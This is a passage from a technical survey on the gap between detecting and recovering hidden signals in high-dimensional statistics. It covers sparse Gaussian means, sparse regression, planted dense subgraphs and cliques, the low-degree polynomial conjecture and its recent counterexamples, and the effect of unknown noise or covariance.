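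Looking only at the largest coordinate amounts to using q = 1 for every signal. This test needs r above (1 − √(1 − β))² for all β, so it is optimal only when β is at least 3/4. At β = 0.6, it needs r above 0.135, while Higher Criticism needs r above 0.1. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) point out in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* that when r is between these values, the most extreme coordinates usually contain no signal, so the evidence lies among the moderately small p-values. Donoho and Jin show that a standard procedure for controlling false discoveries has the same weakness as the largest-coordinate test.

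The boundary describes very large d, and near it d may need to be extremely large before the limit is accurate. With β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, the signal is above the boundary, but Donoho and Jin calculate an expected excess of only 1.6 standard deviations for a million coordinates and 2.3 for ten billion. Both are below the level that the largest score typically reaches under pure noise. With r = 0.1, the figures are 2.8 and 6.1.

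### Finding most of the coordinates, and finding all of them

Recovering a sparse signal mainly means finding its nonzero coordinates. *Variable selection with Hamming loss* (Butucea, Ndaoud and colleagues, 2015) studies how many mistakes this involves, counting both nonzero coordinates missed and zero coordinates wrongly selected. In its model, each coordinate is observed once with Gaussian noise, which is equivalent to observing Z.

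To find most of the signal, we need a cut-off √(2q·log d) that most signal coordinates exceed, so r must be above q. The d^(1−q) noise coordinates above the cut-off must also be few compared with the k = d^(1−β) signal coordinates, so q must be above β. Together these conditions require r > β.

Finding every signal coordinate without a mistake requires a cut-off above all the noise, at about √(2·log d). The smallest of the k signal coordinates, which noise pulls down by about √(2·log k), must still be above the cut-off. This requires r > (1 + √(1 − β))². Butucea and colleagues prove that no method can do better than either threshold.

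| β | Detection | Detection from the largest coordinate | Finding most | Finding all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 2.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 1.73 |

The entries are values of r, and the sample size is proportional to r. At β = 0.6, finding most of the signal coordinates takes 6 times as many samples as detection, and finding all of them takes about 27 times as many. For d = 10,000, ε = 1 and k = 40, the formulas give 74 samples for detection, 442 for finding most of the coordinates and 1,960 for finding all of them. As β approaches 1, all the thresholds approach 1 and the gap disappears. As β approaches 1/2, the detection threshold falls to zero and the ratio of recovery samples to detection samples grows without limit, which is consistent with the logarithmic gap at k = √d.

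These thresholds are also less sharp at practical sizes. Butucea and colleagues give an exact formula for the best rule that judges each coordinate separately, assuming the signal is positive and both k and the strength are known. With 442 samples in the example, this rule misses half of the 40 signal coordinates and adds four or five false ones. With 884 samples, its mistakes total 17 percent of k, and with 1,960 it makes 0.2 mistakes on average. In the million-coordinate example, where Higher Criticism usually detects the signal, the best rule finds about 9 of the 1,000 signal coordinates and adds 5 false ones.

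Ji and Jin (2010), in *UPS delivers optimal phase diagram in high-dimensional variable selection*, found the same two recovery thresholds in regression, for many patterns of correlation between the inputs. When r is below β, the number of mistakes is close to k for every method, no better than selecting nothing. Their method first discards inputs that have little correlation with the labels, then fits the rest in small groups. The lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, can need a stronger signal than their method does, even when each input is correlated only with its two neighbors and the penalty is ideal.

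### Tests on simulated regressions and gene data

Arias-Castro and colleagues compared three tests for sparse regression in simulations. ANOVA (analysis of variance) measures how much of the labels' total variation the inputs could explain. The Max test uses the largest correlation between an input and the labels, and Higher Criticism uses the sorted p-values of all the correlations. The inputs were Gaussian, with 500 or 2,000 samples in 10,000 dimensions and 1,000 or 5,000 samples in 100,000 dimensions. For each of several values of k and r, they ran 1,000 trials in the smaller dimension and 500 in the larger, drawing new inputs for each trial. They scored each test by its smallest error sum over all thresholds. This makes every test look slightly better than it would in use, where the statistician must fix the threshold in advance.

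The Max test got worse as k grew, while ANOVA improved quickly and clearly outperformed it at k = √d. Higher Criticism stayed competitive at every sparsity level. All three tests needed about the same signal strength as when each coordinate was observed directly, even in the three of four designs that had 20 to 100 times as many dimensions as samples. This supports the theory that regression with nearly uncorrelated inputs behaves like the simpler model of direct observation.

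ANOVA also did better with fewer samples because the simulations rescaled every input to the same total length. A given r therefore meant the same strength per coordinate for any n, so fewer samples gave ANOVA less noise to add up without weakening the signal.

Donoho and Jin used Higher Criticism to test whether any gene measurements differed between two types of leukemia (3,571 genes, 38 patients) and between two types of lung cancer (12,533 genes, 32 patients). The scores were 6.1 and 13.3, far above the usual threshold. For leukemia, the p-value was about 0.00005 when they assumed independent normal noise, but about 0.01 when they shuffled the data instead. Both are good evidence of a signal, but the p-value depends heavily on the noise model.

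Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, proved that Higher Criticism remains optimal for a wide range of non-Gaussian distributions when the data have one number per item. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether the test can be adapted to be optimal when each item has several measurements.

Yes-or-no labels can make detection impossible, however strong the signal is. Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2015), in *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression*, show that this happens for sparse signals when each input is nonzero in far fewer than log d samples. Suppose each of 10,000 rare genetic variants occurs in five people, and half of all people have a disease. Even if one variant always causes the disease, finding that all five of its carriers are ill is weak evidence, because about 310 harmless variants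 will also have five ill carriers by chance. With enough carriers per variant, the detection boundary is the same as for Gaussian labels, up to a constant factor.

### All or nothing

For dense signals, the overlap between the best estimate and w grows gradually with the sample size. Sparse signals can behave very differently. Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, study regression in which k of the d coefficients are 1 and the rest are 0. Let s be the ratio of the signal's variance to the noise variance in the labels. The critical sample size is

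n* = 2k·log(d/k)/log(1 + s)

Suppose k is smaller than √d by a factor of some power of d, and s is larger than a constant that depends on that power. With slightly fewer than n* samples, no method recovers any fixed fraction of the nonzero coefficients, but with slightly more, maximum likelihood recovers nearly all of them. For d = 10,000, k = 40 and s = 1,000, n* is about 64.

Counting information explains why. Identifying the k positions takes about k·log(d/k) nats, or 221 in the example. One label can provide at most ½·log(1 + s) nats, or 3.45, and only if the earlier data have not made it any easier to predict. Since 64 × 3.45 is 221, 64 samples are enough to identify the positions only if nearly every label provides the maximum. But then the earlier samples cannot have helped to predict the later labels, so the statistician knows almost nothing about the coefficients until shortly before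 n*.

A dense direction can be partly known, so each new label is a little more predictable than the last and adds less information. With sparse 0/1 coefficients, two random candidates share only k²/d = 0.16 positions on average in the example. The labels must therefore distinguish the candidates close to the true one from a vast number of unrelated ones, which identifies nearly all k positions at once.

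Detection has the same threshold here if the null model matches the variance of the labels, so the gap disappears. No test beats guessing below n*, and detection succeeds above it under a mild extra condition. The plain second-moment method proves that detection is impossible only up to n*/2, again because of rare pairs. Reeves and colleagues extend the proof to n* by conditioning.

The gap returns when the labels are noisy. For small s, log(1 + s) is close to s, and n* becomes 2k·log(d/k)/s, which is the threshold r = β for finding most of the signal. At β = 0.6, Higher Criticism can detect such a signal with about a sixth as many samples. The jump in recovery is less complete if k is a fixed fraction of d instead of a vanishing one, because the error starts to fall before the jump and is still above zero after it.

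Maximum likelihood has to search all possible sets of k positions, about e^258 in the example. Reeves and colleagues note that the lasso finds the exact set quickly with about 2k·log d samples, which is about 740 in the example, more than ten times n*.

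## Hidden communities in networks and matrices

A network usually comes as a single graph, so a statistician looking for a hidden community in it cannot collect more samples, and success depends on the strength of the signal. Detecting that a group of densely connected vertices exists takes a much weaker signal than locating the group, at least when the group is large. There is also a gap between what a statistician could recover with unlimited computing time and what the known fast algorithms can recover.

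### Counting edges

Bresler and Jiang (2023), in *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique*, study the planted dense subgraph model. Under the null model, each pair of the N vertices is joined independently with probability q. Under the planted model, k vertices chosen at random form a hidden group, and pairs inside the group are joined with a higher probability p. We measure the strength of the signal by

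λ² = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q))

so λ is the excess edge probability in units of the standard deviation of a single edge.

The simplest test counts all the edges. The group contains about k²/2 pairs, so it adds (k²/2)(p − q) edges on average. Under the null model, the count has a standard deviation of about N√(q(1 − q)/2). Dividing one by the other gives

k²λ/(√2·N)

and the test works once λ² is well above N²/k⁴. The norm test for a Gaussian mean had to square the coordinates because the signal could be positive in some and negative in others. Here the signal only ever adds edges, so a plain sum is enough.

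If N = 10⁶, k = 10⁵ and q = 0.5, the threshold N²/k⁴ is 10⁻⁸. A test with error rates of about 4 percent needs λ² to be about 25 times larger, which means p = 0.50025. The group then adds 1.24 million edges to about 250 billion, and the standard deviation of the total edge count is 354,000.

The edge count contains no information about where the group is, and at this signal strength the rest of the graph contains very little. Each pair inside the group provides about λ²/2 nats, so the whole graph provides at most about 610 nats. There are about e^325,000 possible groups, so identifying the right one requires about 325,000 nats.

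The same thresholds apply to a matrix of Gaussian noise in which the entries of a hidden k × k block have mean λ instead of zero. Bresler and Jiang note that this planted submatrix problem and the graph problem are equally hard for fast algorithms, up to logarithmic factors, when q is a fixed constant.

### A statistical gap and a computational gap

To see how strong the signal must be for recovery, suppose a helper reveals every member of the group except one. The statistician can look for the last member by counting each remaining vertex's edges to the known members. The true member's count is λ√k standard deviations above average, but the highest count among the nearly N outsiders is also about √(2·log N) standard deviations above average. So even with this help, λ² must be at least of order (log N)/k. Without help, a statistician with unlimited time can recover the group when λ² is of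 the same order, by searching all sets of k vertices for the one with the most edges.

That search is infeasible in practice. A fast alternative is to rank the vertices by degree, their number of edges. A member's degree is higher by about kλ/√N standard deviations, because only its k edges to other members contain signal, while all N of its edges contain noise. Degrees therefore become informative when λ² is about N/k². Methods based on the leading eigenvector of the graph's adjacency matrix also work at this order, and no known fast method works at a smaller order of λ².

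The table gives the three thresholds for λ² when N = 10⁶, ignoring constant factors.

| Group size k | Detection by counting edges, N²/k⁴ | Recovery with unlimited computing, (log N)/k | Fast recovery, N/k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.00014 | 0.00010 |
| 20,000 | 0.000006 | 0.0007 | 0.0025 |
| 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.007 | 0.25 |

For k = 100,000, the gap is purely statistical. Recovery needs λ² to be about 14,000 times as large as detection does, however much computing time is available. The entry for fast recovery is slightly below the statistical limit, which no method can beat, so up to constants, fast recovery needs no larger λ² than slow recovery.

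For k = 20,000, both gaps appear. Between 0.000006 and 0.0007, the statistician can detect the group but no method can locate it. Between 0.0007 and 0.0025, an exhaustive search could locate it, but the known fast methods fail.

For k = 2,000, the exhaustive search is also the better way to detect the group. If some set of 2,000 vertices has far more edges than any such set would have by chance, the graph must contain a planted group. With unlimited computing power, detection and recovery therefore have about the same threshold, 0.007. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) puts the switch between the two detection methods at about k = N^(2/3), which is 10,000 here. Fast methods still have a gap between detection and recovery, because they can detect the group at about 0.06 but locate it only at about 0.25.

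### What low-degree polynomials can do

Nobody has proved that fast recovery below N/k² is impossible. Part of the evidence that it is impossible comes from the low-degree polynomial method, which studies polynomials of low degree in the entries of the data in place of all fast algorithms. Many fast algorithms are close to such polynomials. The edge count has degree 1, and methods based on eigenvectors correspond to degrees of about log N.

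For graphs, we can work out the thresholds by counting small patterns. First center and rescale each edge indicator so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 under the null model. For a pattern with v vertices and e edges, multiply the indicators along each copy of the pattern in the graph, then add up the products. There are about N^v copies, and their products are uncorrelated under the null model, so the sum has a standard deviation of about N^(v/2). Under the planted model, a copy contributes λ^e on average if all its vertices are in the group. About k^v copies qualify. The squared ratio of signal to noise is therefore about

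(k²/N)^v × λ^(2e)

A single edge has v = 2 and e = 1, which gives the threshold N²/k⁴ from before. A path of two edges gives N^(3/2)/k³, and a triangle gives N/k². When k is well above √N, the single edge has the lowest threshold of all patterns.

Recovery uses only patterns attached to the vertex in question. Because that vertex is fixed, each pattern has one fewer free vertex, and a single edge loses its advantage over larger trees. Counting the edges attached to the vertex gives its degree, with threshold N/k², and larger trees attached to the vertex have the same threshold.

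This calculation considers one pattern at a time. Schramm and Wein (2020), in *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials*, ruled out all combinations of patterns up to a given degree. They bounded the smallest mean squared error that a low-degree polynomial can achieve when estimating whether a given vertex belongs to the group. Below about N/k², this error is hardly smaller than the error from ignoring the graph and guessing the average. The proof is harder than for detection because recovery takes place under the planted model, where the patterns are correlated, whereas under the null model they are uncorrelated.

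Schramm and Wein's theorem about polynomials doesn't rely on any unproved hypothesis. Extending it to all fast algorithms requires assuming that if low-degree polynomials fail, so does every polynomial-time algorithm that tolerates some noise. They support this assumption by pointing out that low-degree polynomials are as powerful as all known polynomial-time algorithms for standard test problems such as planted clique and sparse PCA.

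### Reductions from planted clique

The other main evidence comes from the planted clique problem, in which p = 1, so every pair inside the group is joined and the group is called a clique. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reviews what is known for q = 1/2. The largest clique that occurs by chance has about 2·log₂ N vertices, and a brute-force search can detect and recover any planted clique that is noticeably larger. But all known polynomial-time algorithms need a clique of order √N. For N = 10⁶, the chance clique has about 40 vertices, while √N is 1,000.

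The planted clique hypothesis is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect cliques of size below N^(1/2 − c), for any fixed c > 0. To show that another problem is hard under this hypothesis, researchers look for a fast, randomized procedure that turns a pure noise graph into the new problem's null model and a graph with a planted clique into its planted model. A fast test for the new problem would then also detect cliques.

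Bresler and Jiang wanted to show that recovering a dense subgraph is hard by converting clique detection into that problem. They could not use the usual null model, because counting edges easily distinguishes it from the planted model. A successful conversion to those two models would therefore have given a fast way to detect cliques, refuting the planted clique hypothesis.

They solved this by changing the null model. A recovery algorithm only has to work on planted data, so the null could be any model without an unusually dense group of k vertices. They chose a random graph with the same expected number of edges as the planted model, which makes the edge count useless as a test. If a fast algorithm could recover the group under the planted model, running it and checking whether the set it returns is unusually dense would give a fast test against this new null.

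Their conversion needs a slightly stronger hypothesis, that cliques much smaller than √N remain hard to detect even when some information about the clique is known. Specifically, the vertices are divided into k known parts of equal size, and the clique has exactly one vertex in each part. Low-degree polynomials still fail below √N in this setting, as do statistical query algorithms, which can use the data only through averages.

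The hint matters because it leaves exactly one planted entry in each block of the adjacency matrix. The conversion replaces the matrix's zeros and ones with Gaussian numbers that have higher means at the planted entries. A linear transformation then spreads each planted entry over a larger area, and added noise makes the entries independent again. Finally, the conversion turns each number back into an edge or non-edge according to its sign.

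The argument covers only part of the gap. Even when the two models have the same number of edges, members still have more edges than outsiders, so a test based on the variance of the degrees can tell the models apart once λ² is above about N^(3/2)/k³. This is the threshold for a path of two edges. For k = 2,000, it is about 0.125, so a reduction to this null model could explain hardness up to that value at most. Between 0.125 and 0.25, the evidence for hardness comes from results about particular kinds of algorithm, such as low-degree polynomials. Bresler and Jiang also cite a similar lower bound for Markov chain Monte Carlo, which searches by making many small random changes.

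### Predicting recovery limits from detection calculations

Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, found a simpler way to derive limits on recovery, using only the easier calculation for detection. The argument is clearest for the planted submatrix. A statistician has only one matrix Y, but can make two out of it by drawing a second noise matrix Z and forming

A = (Y + κZ)/√(1 + κ²)

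B = (Y − Z/κ)/√(1 + 1/κ²)

for some small κ. The noise in A is independent of the noise in B, because the contributions of Y and Z to their covariance cancel. Both matrices still contain the hidden block. It is slightly weaker in A than in Y and much weaker in B.

A fast algorithm that achieves weak recovery also gives a test with a very low false alarm rate. The statistician runs the algorithm on A and takes the inner product of its estimate with B. If there is a hidden block, the inner product is large with at least a fixed probability. If there is none, B is pure noise independent of the estimate, and the inner product is that large with a probability of only about exp(−cλ²k²), for some constant c.

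To show that no fast test has such a low false-alarm rate, Li considers M matrices, all pure noise except possibly one. A test with that rate could check each matrix in turn, rarely raise a false alarm, and still detect a planted matrix with at least a fixed probability. But if M is large enough, one planted matrix has almost no effect on any low-degree polynomial of the combined data. If the low-degree assumption holds for the combined problem, no fast test can detect the planted matrix with so few false alarms, so no fast algorithm can recover the block.

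Li's result also implies that, for k well above √N and λ² below N/k² by some power of N, weak recovery should take time of about exp(1/λ²), up to small powers of N in the exponent. The best known algorithms match this. One approach is to guess about 2·(log N)/λ² members and then identify the others by their edges to the guessed ones. For N = 10⁶, k = 2,000 and λ² = 0.1, guessing the required 276 members correctly takes about e^1,700 attempts.

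A similar idea applies when computation is unlimited. Detection only requires the chi-squared divergence between the planted and null models to be large, but Li notes that recovery requires it to be exponentially large, because a blind guess has only an exponentially small chance of overlapping noticeably with the signal. Li uses the same approach for the stochastic block model, in which every vertex belongs to one of several communities. This work gives new support to an old conjecture about the signal strength at which fast algorithms begin to do better than guessing.

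### A hidden cycle

In some networks the hidden structure has no boundary between members and outsiders. Mao, Wein and Zhang (2023), in *Detection-Recovery Gap for Planted Dense Cycles*, give each of N vertices a random position on a circle of circumference 1. Two vertices are joined with probability p if they are within τ/2 of each other, and with a lower probability q otherwise. Each vertex has about Nτ others within that distance. The model is a version of the small-world model, which researchers have used to study epidemics and brain networks. The null model has the same expected number of edges, so the edge count does not help detect the structure.

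The best low-degree test counts triangles, using the centered and rescaled indicators. If two vertices are both close to a third, they are often close to each other, so the cycle produces more triangles than chance would. Recovery requires deciding whether two given vertices are close. When p and q are fixed, detection is easy for τ well above N^(−3/4), but recovery is hard for low-degree polynomials until τ reaches about N^(−1/2). For N = 10⁶, ignoring constants, detection is easy and recovery hard when each vertex has between about 32 and 1,000 close neighbors.

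Suppose p = 0.75, q = 0.5 and each vertex has 320 close neighbors. The excess of triangles is then about 3.9 standard deviations, enough for a reliable test. But for a single close pair, the excess of shared neighbors is only about 0.06 standard deviations, so we can detect the signal only by summing over all pairs, as in the norm test.

(The theorem also requires τ to be at most (log N)^(−8). For N = 10⁶ this is below one in a billion, so the example illustrates only how the thresholds scale.)

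### Which subgraphs are hard to find

Cliques and cycles are special cases. Huleihel (2026), in *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs*, asks when a statistician can recover an arbitrary subgraph exactly, for fixed p and q. The answer depends on the subgraph's density, meaning its number of edges per vertex, but the average density is not the right measure. Huleihel first peels off the densest part of the subgraph, then the densest part of what remains, and so on, like the layers of an onion. Exact recovery is possible when the density of the last layer is above a constant times

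(log N)/KL(p‖q)

where KL(p‖q) is the divergence between an edge inside the subgraph and one outside it.

For the lower bound, suppose a helper reveals all the layers except the last. Even so, by Fano's inequality, the statistician cannot find the last layer. For the upper bound, maximum likelihood finds the layers one at a time. The dense group described earlier has only one layer, with a density of about pk/2 in the observed graph and k/2 before any edges are left out. The threshold for λ² is therefore of order (log N)/k, as in the table. If a long path is attached to a clique, exact recovery of the clique and path together is impossible however large the clique is, because the path has only one edge per vertex, but the statistician can still recover the clique.

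Density also determines whether computing limits matter. Huleihel shows that polynomials of degree up to order log N fail to recover the subgraph, even weakly, when it has far fewer than √N edges per vertex. They succeed for many nearly regular subgraphs, including cliques, when these have far more than √N edges per vertex. For detection, *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) shows that a computational gap is possible only if some part of the subgraph has at least order log N edges per vertex. This is why planted cliques have a hard range but planted paths do not. In the version with Gaussian noise, *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* likewise finds no gap for stars, perfect matchings, spanning trees or paths, but finds one for cliques, thick cycles and hypercliques if a conjecture about fast algorithms holds.

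A hyperclique is a clique in a hypergraph, whose edges join three or more vertices. Moving from pairs to triples changes the relative sizes of the two gaps. A group of k vertices contains about k³/6 of the roughly N³/6 triples, so counting triples detects the group when λ² is about N³/k⁶. Each member belongs to about k²/2 triples within the group, so the limit for recovery with unlimited computing falls to order (log N)/k². Recovering the group by ranking vertices by degree requires λ² of about N²/k⁴, and the pattern calculation gives the same order for low-degree polynomials.

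| N = 10⁶, k = 20,000 | Detection | Recovery, unlimited computing | Recovery, low-degree polynomials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.000006 | 0.0007 | 0.0025 |
| Triples | 0.00000002 | 0.00000003 | 0.000006 |

With pairs, the statistical gap is a factor of about 110 and the computational gap is a factor of about 4. With triples, the statistical gap nearly disappears and the computational gap grows to a factor of about 180.

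Tensor PCA is the corresponding problem for a hidden direction. The data are an array of dʳ numbers, and the signal in each entry is proportional to a product of r coordinates of w. When r is at least 3, detection and recovery have thresholds of the same order. The squared signal strength must be of order d with unlimited computing and d^(r/2) for low-degree polynomials. The required sample size in single-index models scales the same way. The hidden group has a detection-recovery gap because its signal has the same sign in every entry where it appears, so summing all the entries can detect it. In tensor PCA, the sign of the signal varies across entries with the coordinates of w, so the signal mostly cancels in the sum.

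### Finding a tree without detecting it

A statistician with independent samples can turn recovery into detection by checking the estimate on fresh data, but this may be impossible with a single graph. Planted trees are an example small enough to work out exactly.

Suppose a graph has a million vertices and about 707 edges on average, so q is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. By chance, it contains on average one pair of edges that share a vertex. The planted model adds another such pair in a random place. The pair forms a path of two edges, which is a small tree.

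A statistician who knows that a path was planted can look for edges that touch. If only one pair touches, it must be the planted one. If several pairs touch, each is equally likely to be the planted one. Across both cases, choosing a touching pair at random is right 63 percent of the time.

Suppose the statistician doesn't know whether a path was planted. The likelihood ratio is the number of touching pairs divided by the average number under the null, and that average is 1. The best test returns "planted" whenever it finds a touching pair. It never misses a planted path, but it gives a false alarm in 63 percent of pure noise graphs. No test has a smaller sum of error probabilities, so strong detection is impossible even though the statistician can usually find the exact path when one is planted. The same is true of any tree of fixed size, if the graph is sparse enough to contain about one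 copy by chance.

With a second graph containing the same hidden path, the statistician could tell whether the path they found was planted by checking whether its two edges appear again. In pure noise, the probability of that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. But there is only one graph, and it contains the path they found whether or not anyone planted it.

Li's method avoids this problem by splitting the matrix into two parts with independent noise, which is possible because the noise is Gaussian. The method also needs the signal in the second part to stand out from the noise in the direction of the estimate. A planted submatrix meets this condition whenever recovery is possible, because λ²k² is then at least of order k·log N.

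### How far to trust the low-degree assumption

The low-degree assumption began as a precise conjecture that Hopkins stated in 2018. For graphs, the null model joins each pair of vertices with probability 1/2, and the planted model must not depend on how the vertices are labeled. The advantage of polynomials up to a given degree is the largest difference any of them can have between its averages under the two models, measured in standard deviations under the null. The conjecture is that if this advantage stays bounded for polynomials of degree up to (log N)^(1+c), for some c > 0, then no polynomial-time test achieves strong detection once a fixed share of the edges has been replaced by random ones.

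The noise is meant to exclude fragile tests. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (Yu, 2026) describes one such test for detecting graphs built from many copies of a small base graph. It checks whether a graph has all the eigenvalues of the base graph, which these graphs always have and a random graph almost never has. Replacing a small share of the edges makes the test useless.

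Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, showed that the conjecture needs its symmetry condition as well as noise. In a suitable error-correcting code, any small set of positions in a random codeword looks perfectly random, so low-degree polynomials can't distinguish the codeword from a random string. Yet a fast decoder can recognize it even after noise has introduced a few errors. This example violates the symmetry condition because it depends on the order of the positions. They also refuted the conjecture as Hopkins had stated it, using a weakness in its definition of noise, and proposed a simple repair.

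In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) gave a counterexample to a version of the conjecture about slower algorithms. The counterexample satisfies the symmetry condition. A test based on decoding detects the signal in N^(O(log N)) steps, even though polynomials have no advantage up to a degree that is a power of N. Under the conjecture, detection should then take nearly exponential time.

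*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproved the remaining version, the one for polynomial-time algorithms. (This is Songtao Mao, who wrote the paper on planted cliques with Kunisky, not Cheng Mao, who wrote the one on planted cycles.) In the construction, each vertex has a hidden point, and an algebraic rule determines from two points whether their vertices are joined. Any set of up to order (log N)^(r−1) edges, where r can be any whole number from 3 up, looks exactly like independent coin tosses. But a test can detect the rule in about N² steps. It takes a small part of the adjacency matrix, adds new rows formed by multiplying existing rows entry by entry, and computes the rank of the result modulo 2. The rank is full for a random graph and lower for a planted one. A small fixed share of random edges doesn't change this, because enough columns remain free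 of errors.

The conjecture is therefore false in its general form, and the failure of low-degree polynomials doesn't by itself prove that a problem is hard. But these counterexamples for graphs were built from error-correcting codes, and nobody has found similar algebraic structure in the planted dense subgraph problem. The low-degree threshold for that problem also matches the best known algorithms, and the conjectured hardness of planted clique separately supports part of the hard range. The evidence for a computational gap in this problem is still good, but it depends more on the particular problem than on a general rule.

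### The planted clique hypothesis in December 2026

The planted clique hypothesis appears to remain unrefuted so far. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes another hypothesis about computational hardness and lists three more that researchers and AI systems refuted within a few weeks that autumn: the 3SUM hypothesis, the all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Planted clique is not on that list, or in the titles of the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that an unreleased OpenAI model produced.

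None of these refutations gives a fast algorithm for planted clique. They concern the hardest possible inputs rather than the random ones in planted clique, and the improvements are too small to matter here. The new hyperclique algorithm finds a clique of fixed size k in about N^((1−ε)k) steps, for a small ε, instead of N^k. If k grows like log N, the improved time is still more than polynomial. Similarly, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older, weaker hypothesis.

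Progress on planted clique has come from lowering the constant in front of √N. Kunisky and Mao wrote in September 2026 that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for cliques much smaller than √N. Before their work, the best algorithm running in close to N² time needed a clique of about 0.61√N vertices, or 607 for N = 10⁶. Their new algorithm finds cliques of 0.332√N vertices, or 332, in the time it takes to multiply two N × N matrices, which is about N^2.25 steps with the multiplication method in OpenAI's collection. Their slower algorithms find cliques of 76 vertices for the same N in about N^4.2 steps. All these sizes are limits for large N, and each is still a fixed multiple of √N.

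As evidence for the hypothesis, Kunisky and Mao cite the failure of many approaches below √N, including low-degree polynomials, Markov chain methods and large families of convex relaxations. But 3SUM and the Exponential Time Hypothesis also had long records of failed attempts. If the planted clique hypothesis were refuted too, Bresler and Jiang's reduction would no longer be evidence that recovering a dense subgraph is hard. Schramm and Wein's theorem would remain true, but we would have much less reason to believe that it describes all fast algorithms.

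## When the test loses its advantage: unknown noise, unknown covariance, corrupted or private data

A test can detect a signal with about √d samples only if the statistician knows quite precisely how the data behave when there is no signal. In practice, the noise level or the correlations between inputs may be unknown, and some samples may be corrupted. Detection can then require many more samples, sometimes as many as recovery, while the number needed for recovery often hardly changes.

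### A test that ignores the inputs

Some detection problems are too easy because the null model specifies too much. In the null model of Ingster and colleagues, the labels are noise of variance 1, so a test can detect a signal from the labels alone by comparing the average of their squares with 1. Under the null model, this average has a standard deviation of √(2/n). A signal of length ε raises the average by ε², so the test works in any dimension once n is well above 1/ε⁴.

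With ε = 1, the signal doubles the variance. If the variance test returns "planted" when the average squared label exceeds 4/3, then 50 samples give about 6 percent false alarms and 3 percent misses in any number of dimensions. The pairwise test, which compares labels with inputs, needs about 1,000 samples for similar error rates when d = 10,000, and about 100,000 when d = 100 million. The variance test needs fewer samples than the pairwise test whenever it can detect the signal with fewer than about d samples.

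The variance test never uses the inputs. Shuffling the labels among them wouldn't change its result, so a positive result is no evidence that the labels depend on the inputs. Labels that are slightly noisier than expected have the same effect as a signal. Detecting a signal with ε² = 0.05 this way takes about 9,000 samples. With that many samples, underestimating the noise variance by 5 percent would produce an equally strong positive result even with no signal.

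A null model with the same label distribution as the planted model removes this shortcut, and the √d figure for regression assumes this kind of null.

The norm test for a Gaussian mean has a similar weakness. With 500 samples in the running example, the signal raises the average of ‖Z‖² from 10,000 to 10,500, but a noise variance of 1.05 instead of 1 would do the same. Here the fix requires almost no extra data. The inner products between different samples average zero under the null model at any noise level, and the 500 samples contain 5 million coordinates from which to estimate that level.

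In *Private High-Dimensional Hypothesis Testing*, Narayanan shows that testing a mean still takes on the order of √d/ε² samples even if the whole covariance matrix is unknown, as long as no direction has a variance above 1. If the covariance is known, the same order of samples is also enough to distinguish a mean of length at most ε/2, rather than exactly zero, from one of length at least ε.

### Unknown noise in sparse regression

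If w has many nonzero coordinates, not knowing the noise level costs only the variance shortcut, and detection still takes about √d/ε² samples. Suppose instead that w has k nonzero coordinates, with k well below √d. Ingster and colleagues found that when the noise variance is known, detection takes an order of samples equal to the smaller of

k·log d/ε² and 1/ε⁴

When the noise variance is unknown, only the first option remains, with ε measured in units of the noise's standard deviation. For d = 10,000 and k = 40, k·log d is 368. Ignoring constants, detecting a signal with ε² = 0.01 takes about 10,000 samples if the noise level is known and 37,000 if it isn't. For ε² below about 0.003, knowing the noise level no longer helps, because the variance test then needs more samples than the first option.

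If n is much smaller than k·log d, an unknown noise level makes detection impossible at any fixed signal-to-noise ratio. With more samples than that, Higher Criticism reaches the best possible threshold, including the constant, even when the noise level is unknown. It correlates each input coordinate with the labels and divides by the norm of the label vector, so rescaling the labels has no effect.

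Recovery of a sparse signal also takes order k·log d/ε² samples. In sparse regression, a large gap between the sample sizes needed for detection and recovery can therefore come entirely from knowing the noise variance. Without that knowledge, the two sample sizes differ by only a constant factor when k is smaller than √d by a factor of some positive power of d.

### Unknown correlations between the inputs

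The pairwise regression test assumes that the statistician knows the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs and can rescale them to have identity covariance. If b is the coefficient vector, the signal explains bᵀΣb of the label's variance, but the average of yᵢyⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ over pairs of samples is bᵀΣ²b. The two are equal when Σ is the identity, but generally not otherwise.

For example, suppose b has length 1 and the inputs have variance 1/2 in its direction. The signal then explains 0.5 of the variance. If b instead has length 1/2 and the inputs have variance 1 in its direction, the signal explains only 0.25. The pairwise average is 0.25 in both cases.

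Kong and Valiant get around this with longer chains of samples. The product

yᵢ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩⟨xⱼ, xₗ⟩yₗ

uses three different samples and has mean bᵀΣ³b, which is 0.125 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Taking three times the pairwise average minus twice the three-sample average gives 0.5 and 0.25, the correct answers. More generally, if b has length at most 1 and the inputs have a variance between 1/2 and 1 in every direction, this combination is off by at most 0.1, apart from sampling error.

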